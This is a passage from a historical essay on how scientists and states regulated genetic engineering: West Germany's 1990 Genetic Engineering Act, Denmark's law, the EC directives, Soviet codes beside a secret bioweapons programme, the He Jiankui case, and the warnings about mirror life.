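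Jasanoff, writing before the dispute revived, judged this an effective way to resolve the conflict. Its weakness was that it bound only the organisations that had taken part. She points out that the unorganised public had no role in the ZKBS, and that the German participants at the 1979 hearing came from large institutions, while several of the foreigners were known activists. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the ministry had also invited by name Rainer Hohlfeld, a German molecular biologist and prominent critic of genetic engineering. But he worked at a Max Planck institute, and the Max Planck Society's administrators regarded him as one of its representatives.

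In 1982 experts from the chemical industry, trade associations and universities reported that existing laws gave the federal government enough authority over industrial uses of biotechnology. Jasanoff expected little dispute from federal officials, since they would have chosen much the same experts. A Hesse court's view of those laws later mattered more than the report.

### The opposition reaches parliament

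According to Gill's *Splicing genes, splitting society* (1995), recombinant DNA attracted little public attention in West Germany until the country's first test-tube babies were born. From 1982 on, critics linked genetic engineering to the manipulation of human embryos. In the same decade, the public learned how far German doctors and scientists, including some from the Max Planck Society's predecessor, had taken part in Nazi racial policy. Opposition to genetic engineering came to include environmentalists, feminists, opponents of nuclear power, parts of the unions, and the Catholic and Protestant churches.

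Molecular biologists thought their critics were confusing different subjects. Hofschneider had pointed out in 1979 that people were calling for a law because test-tube babies troubled them, although the bill covered only work with bacteria. He was right about the bill, but many of the critics were asking what the technique would lead to, and experts on laboratory safety had no special authority on that question.

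The Greens entered the federal parliament in 1983, giving the opposition a party that would raise genetic engineering there. From 1984 to 1987, a parliamentary commission of inquiry examined the technology's "opportunities and risks". The biophysicist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker told it in 1985 that he objected to trial releases of engineered organisms mainly because he thought commercial pressure and technological ambition would turn every successful trial into mass releases that nobody could easily control. Von Schwerin and colleagues credit the inquiry with taking in the critics' views and making the debate more transparent. The Max Planck Society later tried and failed to return to settling matters closely with politicians and industry.

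The Max Planck Society had meanwhile changed how it talked to the public. In 1981 a committee proposed replacing the word "Gentechnologie" with "recombination of genes" and providing information in a "psychologically suitable" form. Jochen Benecke, a physicist at one of the society's institutes, replied that an organisation that avoided questions of ethics and responsibility would run helplessly behind events.

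Industry's stake in genetic research grew in the same years. In 1981 Hoechst, one of the three giant German chemical companies, agreed to pay about $70 million over ten years for a molecular biology department at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The decision embarrassed the research ministry, which had subsidised Hoechst's own biotechnology. Between 1982 and 1987 four German centres for genetic research opened with close ties to industry.

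The guidelines also had gaps. In 1987 Walter Klingmüller, a biologist at Bayreuth, asked the Federal Health Office to approve a release of modified soil bacteria. The office answered that it had no authority, because he had altered the bacteria by letting them exchange genes naturally rather than by joining DNA in a test tube. Klingmüller released them without approval, and many Germans saw this as close to a crime, even though he had broken no rule.

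### The Hoechst insulin plant

Hoechst wanted to make human insulin with engineered bacteria at its Frankfurt site. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes a $40 million project in three stages: growing the bacteria, extracting proinsulin from them, and turning the proinsulin into insulin. Environmental groups challenged the permits. State officials approved the second stage and then reversed their decision, which Hoechst's chairman, Wolfgang Hilger, called "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

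No law dealt specifically with a factory of this kind. In December 1987 the federal cabinet brought industrial plants that used engineered microbes under the ordinary permit system for polluting installations. In a reply to the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, the government explained that these plants needed regulation without further delay and that a special law might follow. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (1989), a January report from the health minister, set out what such a law might contain.

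The ZKBS took part in licensing the plant. In a Bundestag question to the government in early 1990, the Greens quoted official minutes from September 1987 in which the ZKBS urged the state of Hesse to make more use of the committee's expertise in future cases. The Greens concluded that the committee feared Hesse's stricter safety requirements would become the norm, and that it had little interest in high standards because most of its members used the technique. The quoted sentence does not prove this, since any expert committee might want states to consult it more. But the minutes do show the ZKBS trying to influence an industrial permit, although its original job was to advise publicly funded laboratories.

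On 6 November 1989, after a group of citizens sued, the higher administrative court of Hesse, in Kassel, ordered Hoechst to stop building a gene technology plant. The judges held that until parliament specifically allowed the use of gene technology, "plants using genetic technology may not be constructed and operated", as translated in the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

In 1981 firms could carry on under voluntary guidelines because parliament had not passed a law, but under the court's 1989 ruling the lack of a law meant that Hoechst could not build its plant. The ruling concerned one plant, but any other company planning to manufacture with engineered organisms could now expect a similar lawsuit. Industry therefore needed a statute to give its permits a secure basis, even one that brought new duties. Gill adds that companies were used to safety regulation, while the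 law came as a "cultural shock" to academic scientists.

The federal government had decided to legislate and drawn up its bill before the court ruled. The Bioethik-Kommission Rheinland-Pfalz (1990), a state advisory commission that took part in the negotiations, records that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, gave its opinion on the bill on 22 September 1989, more than six weeks before the ruling. Gill is therefore wrong to write that the government drew up the bill when the court ruled. The ruling probably made the law more urgent and weakened industry's reasons for resisting it.

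Since 1981, opponents had gained a party in parliament and learned to use the courts, and firms now had much more money at stake. We cannot tell from West Germany alone which of these changes was decisive. Public distrust by itself is a weaker explanation, because Gill found that West Germans were only slightly more suspicious in opinion polls than other Europeans. German opponents were, however, unusually well organised. This is consistent with the Dutch case, where distrust led to restrictions on research only after unions and parties took it up.

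### What the German Act required

West Germany's parliament completed the Genetic Engineering Act in May 1990, and the act is dated 20 June. Under its first paragraph, the act was meant both to protect people and the environment and to promote genetic engineering. It covered private and public laboratories. All work with genetically modified organisms now required either notifying the authorities or getting their consent, depending on the risk.

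For a release into the environment, the applicant had to meet four conditions:

- The people responsible had to be reliable, meaning that they had not broken relevant rules before.
- The project's supervisor and safety officer had to be competent and able to watch over the release.
- The safety measures had to match the current state of science and technology.
- According to the state of science, the release must not threaten harm that its purpose could not justify.

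If an applicant met these conditions, the authority had to give consent, and it had three months to decide. German nuclear law, by contrast, gave officials wide discretion to refuse. The Act thus gave companies a legal right to go ahead, which voluntary guidelines never did.

In return, they accepted unusually strict liability. An operator had to pay up to 160 million marks for damage from a modified organism, even if the authorities had approved the work, the operator had followed every known precaution, and nobody could have foreseen the danger. Injured people had to show which organism had harmed them and who had released it, but the law then presumed that the genetic modification had caused the harm unless the operator could prove otherwise.

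Industry and scientific organisations soon campaigned against the Act. In 1992 they blamed it for part of Germany's economic trouble, and the three big chemical companies bought large newspaper advertisements. That November a parliamentary committee asked the government to report on problems with the law and compare it with the rules in France, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan (Deutscher Bundestag, 1992). In 1993 parliament eased the procedures for small-scale laboratories and abolished the oral hearings at which citizens could object to field trials.

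There is no sign in the figures that the Act stopped research. Gill counts 704 small-scale scientific laboratories in 1987, 1,254 in 1990 and 1,929 in 1993. The last number is somewhat uncertain because he obtained it by adding new applications to the 1990 total. The number of commercial laboratories stayed at about 60. Germany approved only five field trials from 1990 to 1993, but more than twenty in 1995 alone.

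Gill attributes the slow start partly to public suspicion and partly to plant breeders who saw little need for the technique. Several of his sources said that Hoechst had asked respected researchers to run the first trials and prepare the way for the chemical companies. State officials also enforced the law strictly because so many people were watching. At one trial, because of the weather, the scientists announced their sowing one day in advance instead of the required three, and someone reported them. The Hoechst factory did not begin production until the late 1990s.

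### Denmark legislates first

In 1979 the Max Planck Society feared that West Germany would become the first country with a law on genetic engineering. Denmark became the first instead. It had started with the British code, but in June 1986 its parliament passed the Environment and Gene Technology Act despite EMBO's objections. The law covered industrial production as well as research, and banned the release of engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved a particular release.

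Denmark passed a statute even though it was home to Novo and Nordisk, two of the world's main insulin producers. This suggests that a government may legislate even when its industry has a lot to lose. But Danish companies, unlike Hoechst, already had a law under which they could apply for permission, so no court had the chance to rule that such a law was required.

Stewart (1989), a Harvard law professor, wrote in *International Aspects of Biotechnology and Its Use in the Environment* that Denmark had "essentially prohibited" field releases. He also wrote that he knew of no comprehensive new biotechnology law in any country, so he is a more reliable source on practice than on legislation. The Danish Act made environmental officials responsible for what had started as a question of laboratory safety, which made sense once companies wanted to use organisms outdoors.

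### The European Community

The European Commission, which proposes the Community's laws, had already tried to regulate recombinant DNA in the late 1970s. Its first draft directive would have required permission from a national authority before anyone began research. Teichmann records that the rule would also have covered developing, using and even acquiring recombinant material.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords objected that prior authorisation would hold back European research in a highly competitive field and expose companies' secrets. The United States had just relaxed its own controls, which made the timing worse. Britain already required every laboratory to notify GMAG, so it objected more to needing permission and to Community control than to telling an authority about the work.

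In June 1982 the member governments settled for a recommendation that laboratories notify national authorities of their recombinant DNA work. It was not binding, so each country could go on as before. Scientists had won at the European level, as they had in West Germany a year earlier.

By the end of the decade, the lack of common rules had become a problem for trade. Stewart found that Denmark practically banned releases, Britain allowed some after informal consultation, and France had allowed a number of them. Spain, Portugal, Italy and Greece had no regulation. A company could take a risky field trial to a country without rules. Someone had proposed such a test in Italy, and the plan failed only because news of it leaked. Differing standards could also keep one country's products out of another. Ottoson (1992) observes in *Regulation of Biotechnology in the European Community* that the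 Community was tightening and harmonising its standards while the United States was easing the burden on companies.

The Community adopted two directives in April 1990. Directive 90/219 covered the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories. Directive 90/220 covered releasing modified organisms into the environment and selling products that contained them. A directive takes full effect only through each member state's own legislation. Hasskarl (1994), in *Biotechnologie in der Rechtsordnung der Europäischen Union aus deutscher Sicht*, gives 23 October 1991 as the deadline for writing the contained-use rules into national law.

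Every member state, even the southern countries that had no rules to replace, had to write the Community's rules into its own law, whatever its voters, unions or scientists thought. Most of the resulting laws are evidence about the Community's politics, so the twelve cannot be counted as separate cases of a public rejecting scientist-led governance.

West Germany is an exception because, Gill finds, it would have passed its law even without the directives. In 1992 the Commission complained that the German Act failed to comply with them on several points, some of which Germany corrected in 1993. Meanwhile, its government and chemical industry were lobbying to loosen the directives themselves. Gill suspects that politicians found it easier to pursue looser rules in Brussels than at home, where they would have faced more opposition.

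### What the experts kept

The German Act greatly changed the legal force of the rules but did much less to the committee that applied them. Gill describes the ZKBS before and after:

| | Under the 1978 guidelines | Under the 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 | 15 |
| Scientists | 8 | 10 |
| Scientists required to work with genetic engineering | 4 | 6 |
| Nominees of organisations | 4 | 5 |
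| Nominees of environmental groups | 0 | 1 |
| Ministry in charge | Research | Health |

Scientists held two-thirds of the seats on the ZKBS in both periods. The share reserved for people who used the technique rose from a third to two-fifths. The ZKBS also continued to decide each experiment's risk and containment level, the task that had given scientists most of their influence under the guidelines.

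Environmental groups gained little from their seat on the ZKBS. The committee met in private, decided by majority and published only a thin annual report. Members could record a dissenting opinion if they gave adequate grounds, but the environmental nominee and the deputy complained that the majority usually ruled their grounds inadequate. Both resigned in 1993. Gill heard this account at a meeting of environmental groups, so it gives only one side. But the chairman publicly declared that the committee served as a counterweight to public suspicion, which made the charge of partiality more believable.

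Still, scientists had lost the power to decide whether there would be binding rules and whom they would cover, so Gill goes too far in treating the arrangement mainly as a victory for the technology's supporters. The ZKBS now advised an authority whose staff had grown from about five to about 65, and these officials handled many of the details between the commission's monthly meetings. A field trial also needed the consent of the federal environment agency and an agricultural research agency. State governments licensed and inspected laboratories, and Hesse, governed by Social Democrats and Greens, had a long conflict with Hoechst.

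Scientists kept much of their influence over what the rules meant, because the Act tied approval to the state of science. Officials presented their decisions as following from the law and objective knowledge, but two regulators whom Gill interviewed admitted that even normal risk assessment was full of value judgements. One official, a microbiologist, thought the authorities should say so openly. An applicant could have asked a court to decide how much evidence of safety the law required, but as far as Gill knew in 1995, nobody had.

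## The Soviet Union and its allies: strict rules on paper and a secret weapons programme

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had stricter rules on recombinant DNA than the United States, at least on paper. Scientists had written them on a Western model, and the government had accepted them. The rules were binding on every laboratory in the country, and inspectors could stop an experiment. In the same years the government was running a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, which was the most dangerous work in the country. This makes the Soviet Union the hardest case for anyone who thinks scientist-led governance can transfer across political systems.

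### A compulsory code for six laboratories

At the time of Asilomar, according to Teichmann, the Soviet health ministry said it placed no restrictions on basic or applied work with DNA. After the conference, a Recombinant DNA Commission attached to an interagency council on molecular biology and genetics drafted provisional guidelines, which the country's chief sanitary inspector and its central trade union council then approved. Russell records that the commission consisted of eight scientists, who took account of American and British rules. The provisional guidelines were close to the NIH Guidelines in basic design.

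The main difference was that the guidelines were legally binding on all Soviet genetic engineering, including industrial work. Institutions needed authorisation, and laboratory workers and safety officers needed special training. Local biosafety commissions, the State Sanitary Inspection and a control group from the Recombinant DNA Commission all took part in monitoring. Anyone who broke the rules would be "legally answerable". Teichmann found no explanation of the phrase, but Russell lists the loss of a licence to continue the work as a penalty.

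Soviet officials could cover everyone with a single code from the health authorities, without a statute, because the Soviet Union had no private firms. It also had no independent parties, unions or newspapers to dispute the code. The trade union council answered to the Communist Party, so its approval was very different from the pressure that British unions put on the Williams working party.

The code also placed little burden on Soviet research. The COGENE survey reported only six Soviet laboratories using the technique in 1980, all at relatively low containment. Inspectors had the power to stop work, but that is weak evidence that they ever did, since they and the laboratories belonged to the same state and no independent court or newspaper could check on either.

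### The codes in eastern Europe

Five Soviet allies had rules of their own by 1980. The table draws on Russell's entries for each country.

| | Laboratories | Models for the rules | Central committee | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 6 | American, British | 8 scientists | Order to stop work, loss of licence |
| East Germany | 5 | American, British, Dutch | 8 scientists, a jurist, a trade unionist | Loss of licence |
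| Czechoslovakia | 3 | American, Soviet, West German | Not reported | Loss of research funds, fines |
| Poland | 3 | American | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hungary | 1 or 2 | American | Scientists only | Legally enforceable, penalty not reported |
| Bulgaria | At least 1 | American, Soviet | No public representatives | Not reported |

The Soviet Union's allies all drew on the American rules, and only Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia also borrowed from the Soviet ones. Czechoslovakia borrowed from West Germany as well, and East Germany looked to the Netherlands, where the government was unusually cautious. Biologists in these countries evidently read the same documents as their Western colleagues and had some freedom to choose among them.

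Most of the countries in Russell's survey that gave their rules legal force were one-party states. Their governments had fewer interests to satisfy than the democracies that had considered a law and dropped it. Officials could presumably rewrite a code as easily as they had issued it. The six one-party states also had only about twenty laboratories between them, less than half the British total.

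The legal force of these codes was therefore not a sign that the public had gained control over scientists, as it partly was in West Germany. In the three countries whose committees Russell describes by occupation, scientists held all or nearly all the seats. The arrangement resembled the American one, except that the state could punish violations. But legal rules protect people from a laboratory only if the state is willing to enforce them against that laboratory.

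### Why a leading biologist promoted military uses

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since about 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) tries to explain why it built a much larger programme around genetic engineering just as the United States was giving up such weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own sometime between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It violated the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975.

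Part of the explanation is the poor state of Soviet biology. From the 1930s the agronomist Trofim Lysenko persuaded Stalin, and later Khrushchev, to suppress genetics in favour of his theories about crops. Some geneticists kept working by taking jobs under false pretences in institutes of physics and chemistry. The government dropped Lysenko's doctrine after 1964, but many of his followers still ran laboratories. By the early 1970s, Zilinskas writes, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, let alone how to apply the new methods from the West.

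The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to close this gap. He had joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. He was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the country's highest political body. In Zilinskas's account, Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to promote its military benefits. He could tell the leadership that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering for weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up.

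Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected from the programme in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov put this case to the party's Central Committee in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin in 1938 for nuclear weapons. Former colleagues also say Ovchinnikov remarked that nobody would pay for ten new medicines but that one weapon would get full support, though Zilinskas acknowledges that this quotation may be apocryphal. Several former weapons scientists thought that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted political power and money for researchers he favoured.

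The campaign succeeded. A top-secret edict in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the weapons programme. In 1974 the government issued an open edict on biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry.

Zilinskas draws on the historian Nikolai Krementsov, who described Soviet science as totally dependent on "its sole patron", the party and state bureaucracy. Party committees had to approve appointments down to the head of a laboratory. American molecular biologists also depended heavily on one funder, the NIH, but they could take a dispute to Congress or the newspapers, or leave for a company. Professional self-interest played a role in both countries, but American institutions rewarded restraint while Soviet ones rewarded weapons work. The biologists at Asilomar postponed experiments partly to keep control of their field,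 whereas Ovchinnikov offered his government a military use for the same technique partly to build up his own field.

### How much the scientists' motives explain

Ovchinnikov could not have created the programme alone, because the military's General Staff had the final say on new weapons. Its main advocate for this one was General Yefim Smirnov, who had overseen biological weapons since the 1950s. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made Smirnov's programme pointless, but genetic engineering gave him a reason to keep it.

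The Soviet military also did not believe that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 four Soviet officials, led by the health minister, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The minister complained that the visit was superficial, and security officers later told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. The United States was partly to blame for this belief, because in the late 1960s its government had begun a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of a 2012 book by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. Zilinskas adds that the Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China in 1969, and that some former Soviet weapons scientists believed China was the intended target.

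A secret decree issued in August 1967, before Ovchinnikov had much influence, called for Soviet chemical and biological preparations to match the American ones. His lobbying therefore probably explains why the programme turned to genetic engineering better than it explains why the government wanted biological weapons at all.

The evidence for even this conclusion is thin. The Russian archives are closed, and disclosing information about the programme is a crime in Russia. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists, along with dozens of other people. The scientists came from Biopreparat, where even managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions. Pasechnik had never read the famous memorandum and learned of it from friends in the Academy. Such people would have heard more about a prominent scientist's lobbying than about arguments among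 generals, so they may have exaggerated Ovchinnikov's part. He died in 1988 and could not dispute their accounts. Defectors and retired weapons scientists also had a reason to blame someone above them.

Some support for Ovchinnikov's role comes from a later director of his institute, who praised him for convincing the leadership to fund a large programme of what the director called "biosecurity". But the director dated the first government decree to 1973, while Zilinskas dates the first secret edict to 1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

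The existence of the programme is much more certain than the motives behind it. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the country had run an offensive programme that violated the convention. Russian officials have since resumed denying it.

### Did the transfer fail?

The Soviet Union adopted much of the American arrangement. Its technical rules were similar but had greater legal force, and scientists filled the central commission. The six laboratories that COGENE counted may have followed these rules, and there is no evidence in the history of the weapons programme that ordinary university biologists ignored them.

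The code was supposed to cover all Soviet genetic engineering, including the work in the weapons laboratories, but civilian inspectors could do little to enforce it there. Zilinskas explains that the weapons programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because an international treaty was about to make it illegal. Very few officials or officers had the special clearance it required, and probably only a handful of people on the General Staff knew of it when the leadership decided to expand it. A sanitary inspector without clearance could hardly have entered such a laboratory, let alone closed it. Some of the eight commissioners may have learned of the programme through other posts, but they would have had little power to object.

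The arrangement probably transferred to open research but never reached military research. One-party states can enforce rules harshly against a scientist, as China later did over gene-edited babies, but the Soviet government would have had to enforce this code against itself. The American rules had a gap too, but Americans knew that the private firms existed and could argue about whether to regulate them. Soviet citizens could not debate laboratories whose purpose was a state secret.

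The American biologists had also left weapons out of their original proposal. Two drafts of the Berg letter included a paragraph that warned of new biological weapons and urged citizens, scientists and officials to prevent them, but the signatories removed it. James Watson later said they did so because the subject would have involved classified information and because nobody believed a moratorium would stop the CIA or the army. Russell rejects the first reason because the danger was still conjectural, and suspects that Berg's group wanted to avoid sensationalism.

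Two other scientists, Martin Kaplan of the World Health Organization and the Danish biologist Ole Maaløe, did raise the question in time. They spoke in the late summer of 1974 at the annual meeting of Pugwash, an international forum of scientists concerned with disarmament. The forty or fifty people present wanted the American National Academy of Sciences to hear of their concern. A warning in the Berg letter would have reached far more people, but it probably would not have changed Soviet policy, which the leadership had settled about three years earlier.

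The Soviet case also complicates two of the candidate conditions for transfer. The country had no private industry and almost no open mass politics, which made the code easy to introduce. It also meant that no reporter, opposition politician or independent union was free to investigate the military laboratories. Although no company stood to profit from looser rules, the state had a security stake that overrode the rules.

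### What colleagues abroad could see

Foreign biologists could read the Soviet guidelines, which an American technical bulletin reprinted in English in June 1978. They could also meet Soviet colleagues at conferences and on COGENE, where the Soviet Union had a representative, and read some publications from institutes connected with the military effort. Zilinskas notes in an article on the Soviet anti-plague laboratories that their scientists published some of their work, but Soviet journals never identified it as defence research. Gaps in the published record were also hard to interpret, because Soviet biology was widely known to be behind.

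Soviet readers could learn much more about the United States. In 1977, when the Soviet programme was still almost invisible, two retired Soviet generals claimed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, an American magazine, that the United States had long been researching "genetic weapons". They cited American defence budget documents. Joshua Lederberg, who had voted against the Asilomar statement, took the article seriously enough to check the convention's wording for gaps in his own country's obligations. In a February 1977 memorandum he noted that a synthetic molecule might count as neither a biological agent nor a toxin, and he proposed that the American government formally declare such weapons forbidden.

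In October 1986, Lederberg led an American delegation to Moscow for two days of talks on biological weapons with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. They met at Ovchinnikov's institute, though he was abroad. According to its later director, the institute was one of five in the Academy that carried out the government's decrees on "biosecurity". *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences* (1986), the American record of the talks, reports that the two sides quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. Several Soviet scientists described their research and invited the Americans to visit their laboratories.

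The most sensitive subject was the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. Spores had escaped from a military production plant and drifted over part of the city and six villages, as Zilinskas describes, but the official explanation was that people had eaten contaminated meat. A physician who had treated the victims gave the visitors a two-hour lecture with slides from the autopsies, and he and a colleague answered more questions the next day.

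Lederberg had "very little doubt" afterwards that the doctors had described an outbreak of intestinal anthrax from their own experience. In his private notes of 12 October, he called the outbreak a secondary issue and advised that the United States would be extremely imprudent to keep citing it as evidence of a violation. He was wrong about the outbreak, but he recognised that the doctors had no records of how the disease had spread and that nothing they told him showed what the military site was for. He suggested asking whether the Soviet government would allow some form of inspection there.

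Lederberg was one of the best-qualified people in the world to judge what he heard, and he had worked on the control of biological weapons for sixteen years. He also had understandable reasons to find his hosts convincing. Most of the Soviet scientists seemed to know little about biological weapons, and some said that officials had told them about Sverdlovsk only to prepare them for the meeting. One of the doctors said she had learned only that August that the outbreak had any political significance. The one delegate from the defence ministry did not speak at all. Scientists can sincerely reassure a foreign colleague about work that their own government has hidden from them both.

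Secret work is a serious problem for any arrangement that depends on reputation and publication. The Australian voluntary system assumed that everyone in a small field would know who was doing the experiments. In the Soviet Union, a biologist could have a good reputation abroad for published work while colleagues, or the same biologist, did secret work that nobody abroad could judge. The Soviet delegates in 1986 were eager for joint research, and one of them complained that American policy restricted their access to biotechnology, so foreign scientists did have something to withhold. But nobody could use that as a sanction against a programme they could not show to exist.

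Inspection would have been difficult too. Lederberg told the meeting that a weapons facility could be fairly small and hard to distinguish from permitted research, and that defensive work on vaccines used much the same tools. The convention relied largely on governments cooperating to show that they were obeying it. Western intelligence agencies did little better than the scientists. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value".

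In June 1990 the Soviet government was still reporting its civilian rules to the UN, in a two-page summary for the *Inventory of existing safety guidelines in biotechnology* (1990). By then Pasechnik had defected and was telling British and American officials about weapons work that fifteen years of scientific exchange had not revealed. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

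## Later attempts in biology: heritable gene editing and mirror life

Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of Asilomar's organisers, tried the same method again forty years later. In January 2015 they joined a small group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists in Napa, California, to discuss whether anyone should edit the genes of human embryos. Such edits are heritable, because the child who grows from the embryo can pass them on. Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley biochemist who had helped develop CRISPR, called the meeting. CRISPR uses a short piece of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the genome.

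Scientists would find it harder to govern themselves this time because thousands of laboratories could afford CRISPR and fertility clinics all over the world knew how to transfer an embryo to a womb. Chinese biologists were also among the leaders in the field.

### The 2015 summit

The Napa group published its advice in *Science* that March. It asked scientists to discourage any attempt to make a genetically modified baby, even in countries with lax rules, and called for an international meeting. In April a team in Guangzhou reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos, having deliberately chosen embryos that could not develop into babies. An agreement that left out China would now have had little effect.

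The meeting took place in Washington in December 2015. Its hosts were the American academies of sciences and medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution. In a closing statement, the organisers set out what they wanted:

- Laboratory research on embryo editing could continue, but nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.
- Any clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Regulators would also have to oversee it.
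- The academies should create a continuing forum to work towards common international norms.

The organisers did not call this a moratorium or say who would judge whether society had reached a consensus. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies made the position less clear by concluding that clinical trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. A researcher who wanted to go ahead could now cite the academies in support.

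### He Jiankui

In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for little medical benefit.

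He Jiankui knew about the norm. He had discussed embryo editing with prominent American scientists, and several of them learned of his plans or the pregnancy before the announcement. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none spoke out publicly, and it was not obvious whom they should have told.

Chinese rules had not stopped him either. A 2003 health ministry standard forbade clinics to alter embryos' genes for reproduction but carried no criminal penalty. In January 2019, investigators for Guangdong province reported that he had raised his own money, forged an ethics approval and deliberately evaded supervision. The main sanction behind the NIH Guidelines, the loss of a grant, would have been useless against someone who had raised his own money.

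More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly signed an open letter calling the experiment crazy, and the organisers of the Hong Kong summit called it irresponsible. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China had no law that specifically made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The official account of the verdict also revealed that a third baby had been born.

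The government then filled the gap in the law and added several layers of ethical review:

| In force | Measure | Effect on this research |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Civil Code | Work on human genes and embryos must obey the law and must not endanger health or violate ethics |
| March 2021 | Amendment to the Criminal Law | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo can bring up to seven years in prison |
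| December 2023 | National rules on ethics review | Outside experts must re-examine high-risk projects, including basic research that alters embryos' genes |
| July 2024 | Ethical guidelines on human genome editing | No clinical research on heritable editing |
| May 2026 | State Council regulation on new biomedical techniques | Clinical studies must register with the health authorities, and routine use needs approval |

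China thus adopted a scientists' norm in 2015 and replaced it with statutes about five years later. West Germany took more than a decade to do something similar, after a fight involving parties, unions and courts that the Chinese leadership did not need to have. The Chinese leadership also had no secret interest in the work, as the Soviet government had in its weapons laboratories, so it was free to make an example of the offender.

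The WHO responded by forming a committee of 18 experts. Metzl, a member, writes in *Our WHO Expert Committee Report on Human Genome Editing* that the committee took more than two years to produce a position paper, recommendations and a governance framework. All three were advice that governments were free to ignore.

### How much credit the norm deserves

The norm may have worked better than the He Jiankui case suggests. Scientific bodies almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and could do so within days because they already had an agreed standard. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but he held back, and Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. A third summit, in London in 2023, repeated that heritable editing was unacceptable for the time being. Nobody seems to have openly announced another birth from an edited embryo since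 the three in China.

However, scientists who considered repeating He Jiankui's experiment after 2019 had to fear legal punishment as well as their colleagues' disapproval. They knew that he had gone to prison, and heritable editing is illegal in most countries, as the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The lack of announcements is also weaker evidence than it seems that nobody has repeated the experiment. He Jiankui published videos about the twins because he expected admiration, but anyone who repeated the experiment now would have good reason to hide it.

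The norm probably restrains the great majority of scientists, who care about their standing, but one determined person was enough to break it. Companies also had little money at stake during most of these years, and that may be changing. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million for research into whether it could edit embryos safely.

### The warning about mirror life

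Biologists tried to act on mirror life before anyone could create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, published a warning in *Science*. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* argues that immune systems rely on the shapes of molecules and might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, it would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial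 fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The group thought that scientists were at least ten years from being able to make a mirror bacterium.

Some of the same people had recently wanted to build mirror life. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation. John Glass, who was there, recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. The biologists who discussed plasmids at Asilomar lacked much the same expertise.

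The alarm came from outside that group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in catastrophic risks, began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt shared his worries with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other experts, who could not reassure him. Through 2023 and 2024 a growing group tried to refute the idea that mirror cells would be an existential threat, but ended up writing a 299-page technical report supporting it.

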